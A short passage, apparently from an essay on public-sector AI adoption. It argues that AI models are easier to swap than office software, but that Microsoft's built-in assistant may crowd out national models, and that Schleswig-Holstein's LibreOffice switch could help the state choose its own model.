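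Compatibility should cause fewer problems with models than it did for Munich. People instruct a model in ordinary language, and most programs exchange plain text with it, so a ministry can replace one model with another more easily than it can replace Windows. But Microsoft builds an AI assistant into Word and Excel. Officials who already have those programs open may never try the national model, just as Android users may never download Naver's app. Schleswig-Holstein's switch to LibreOffice could therefore make it easier for the state to choose its own AI model, although it began the switch for other reasons.
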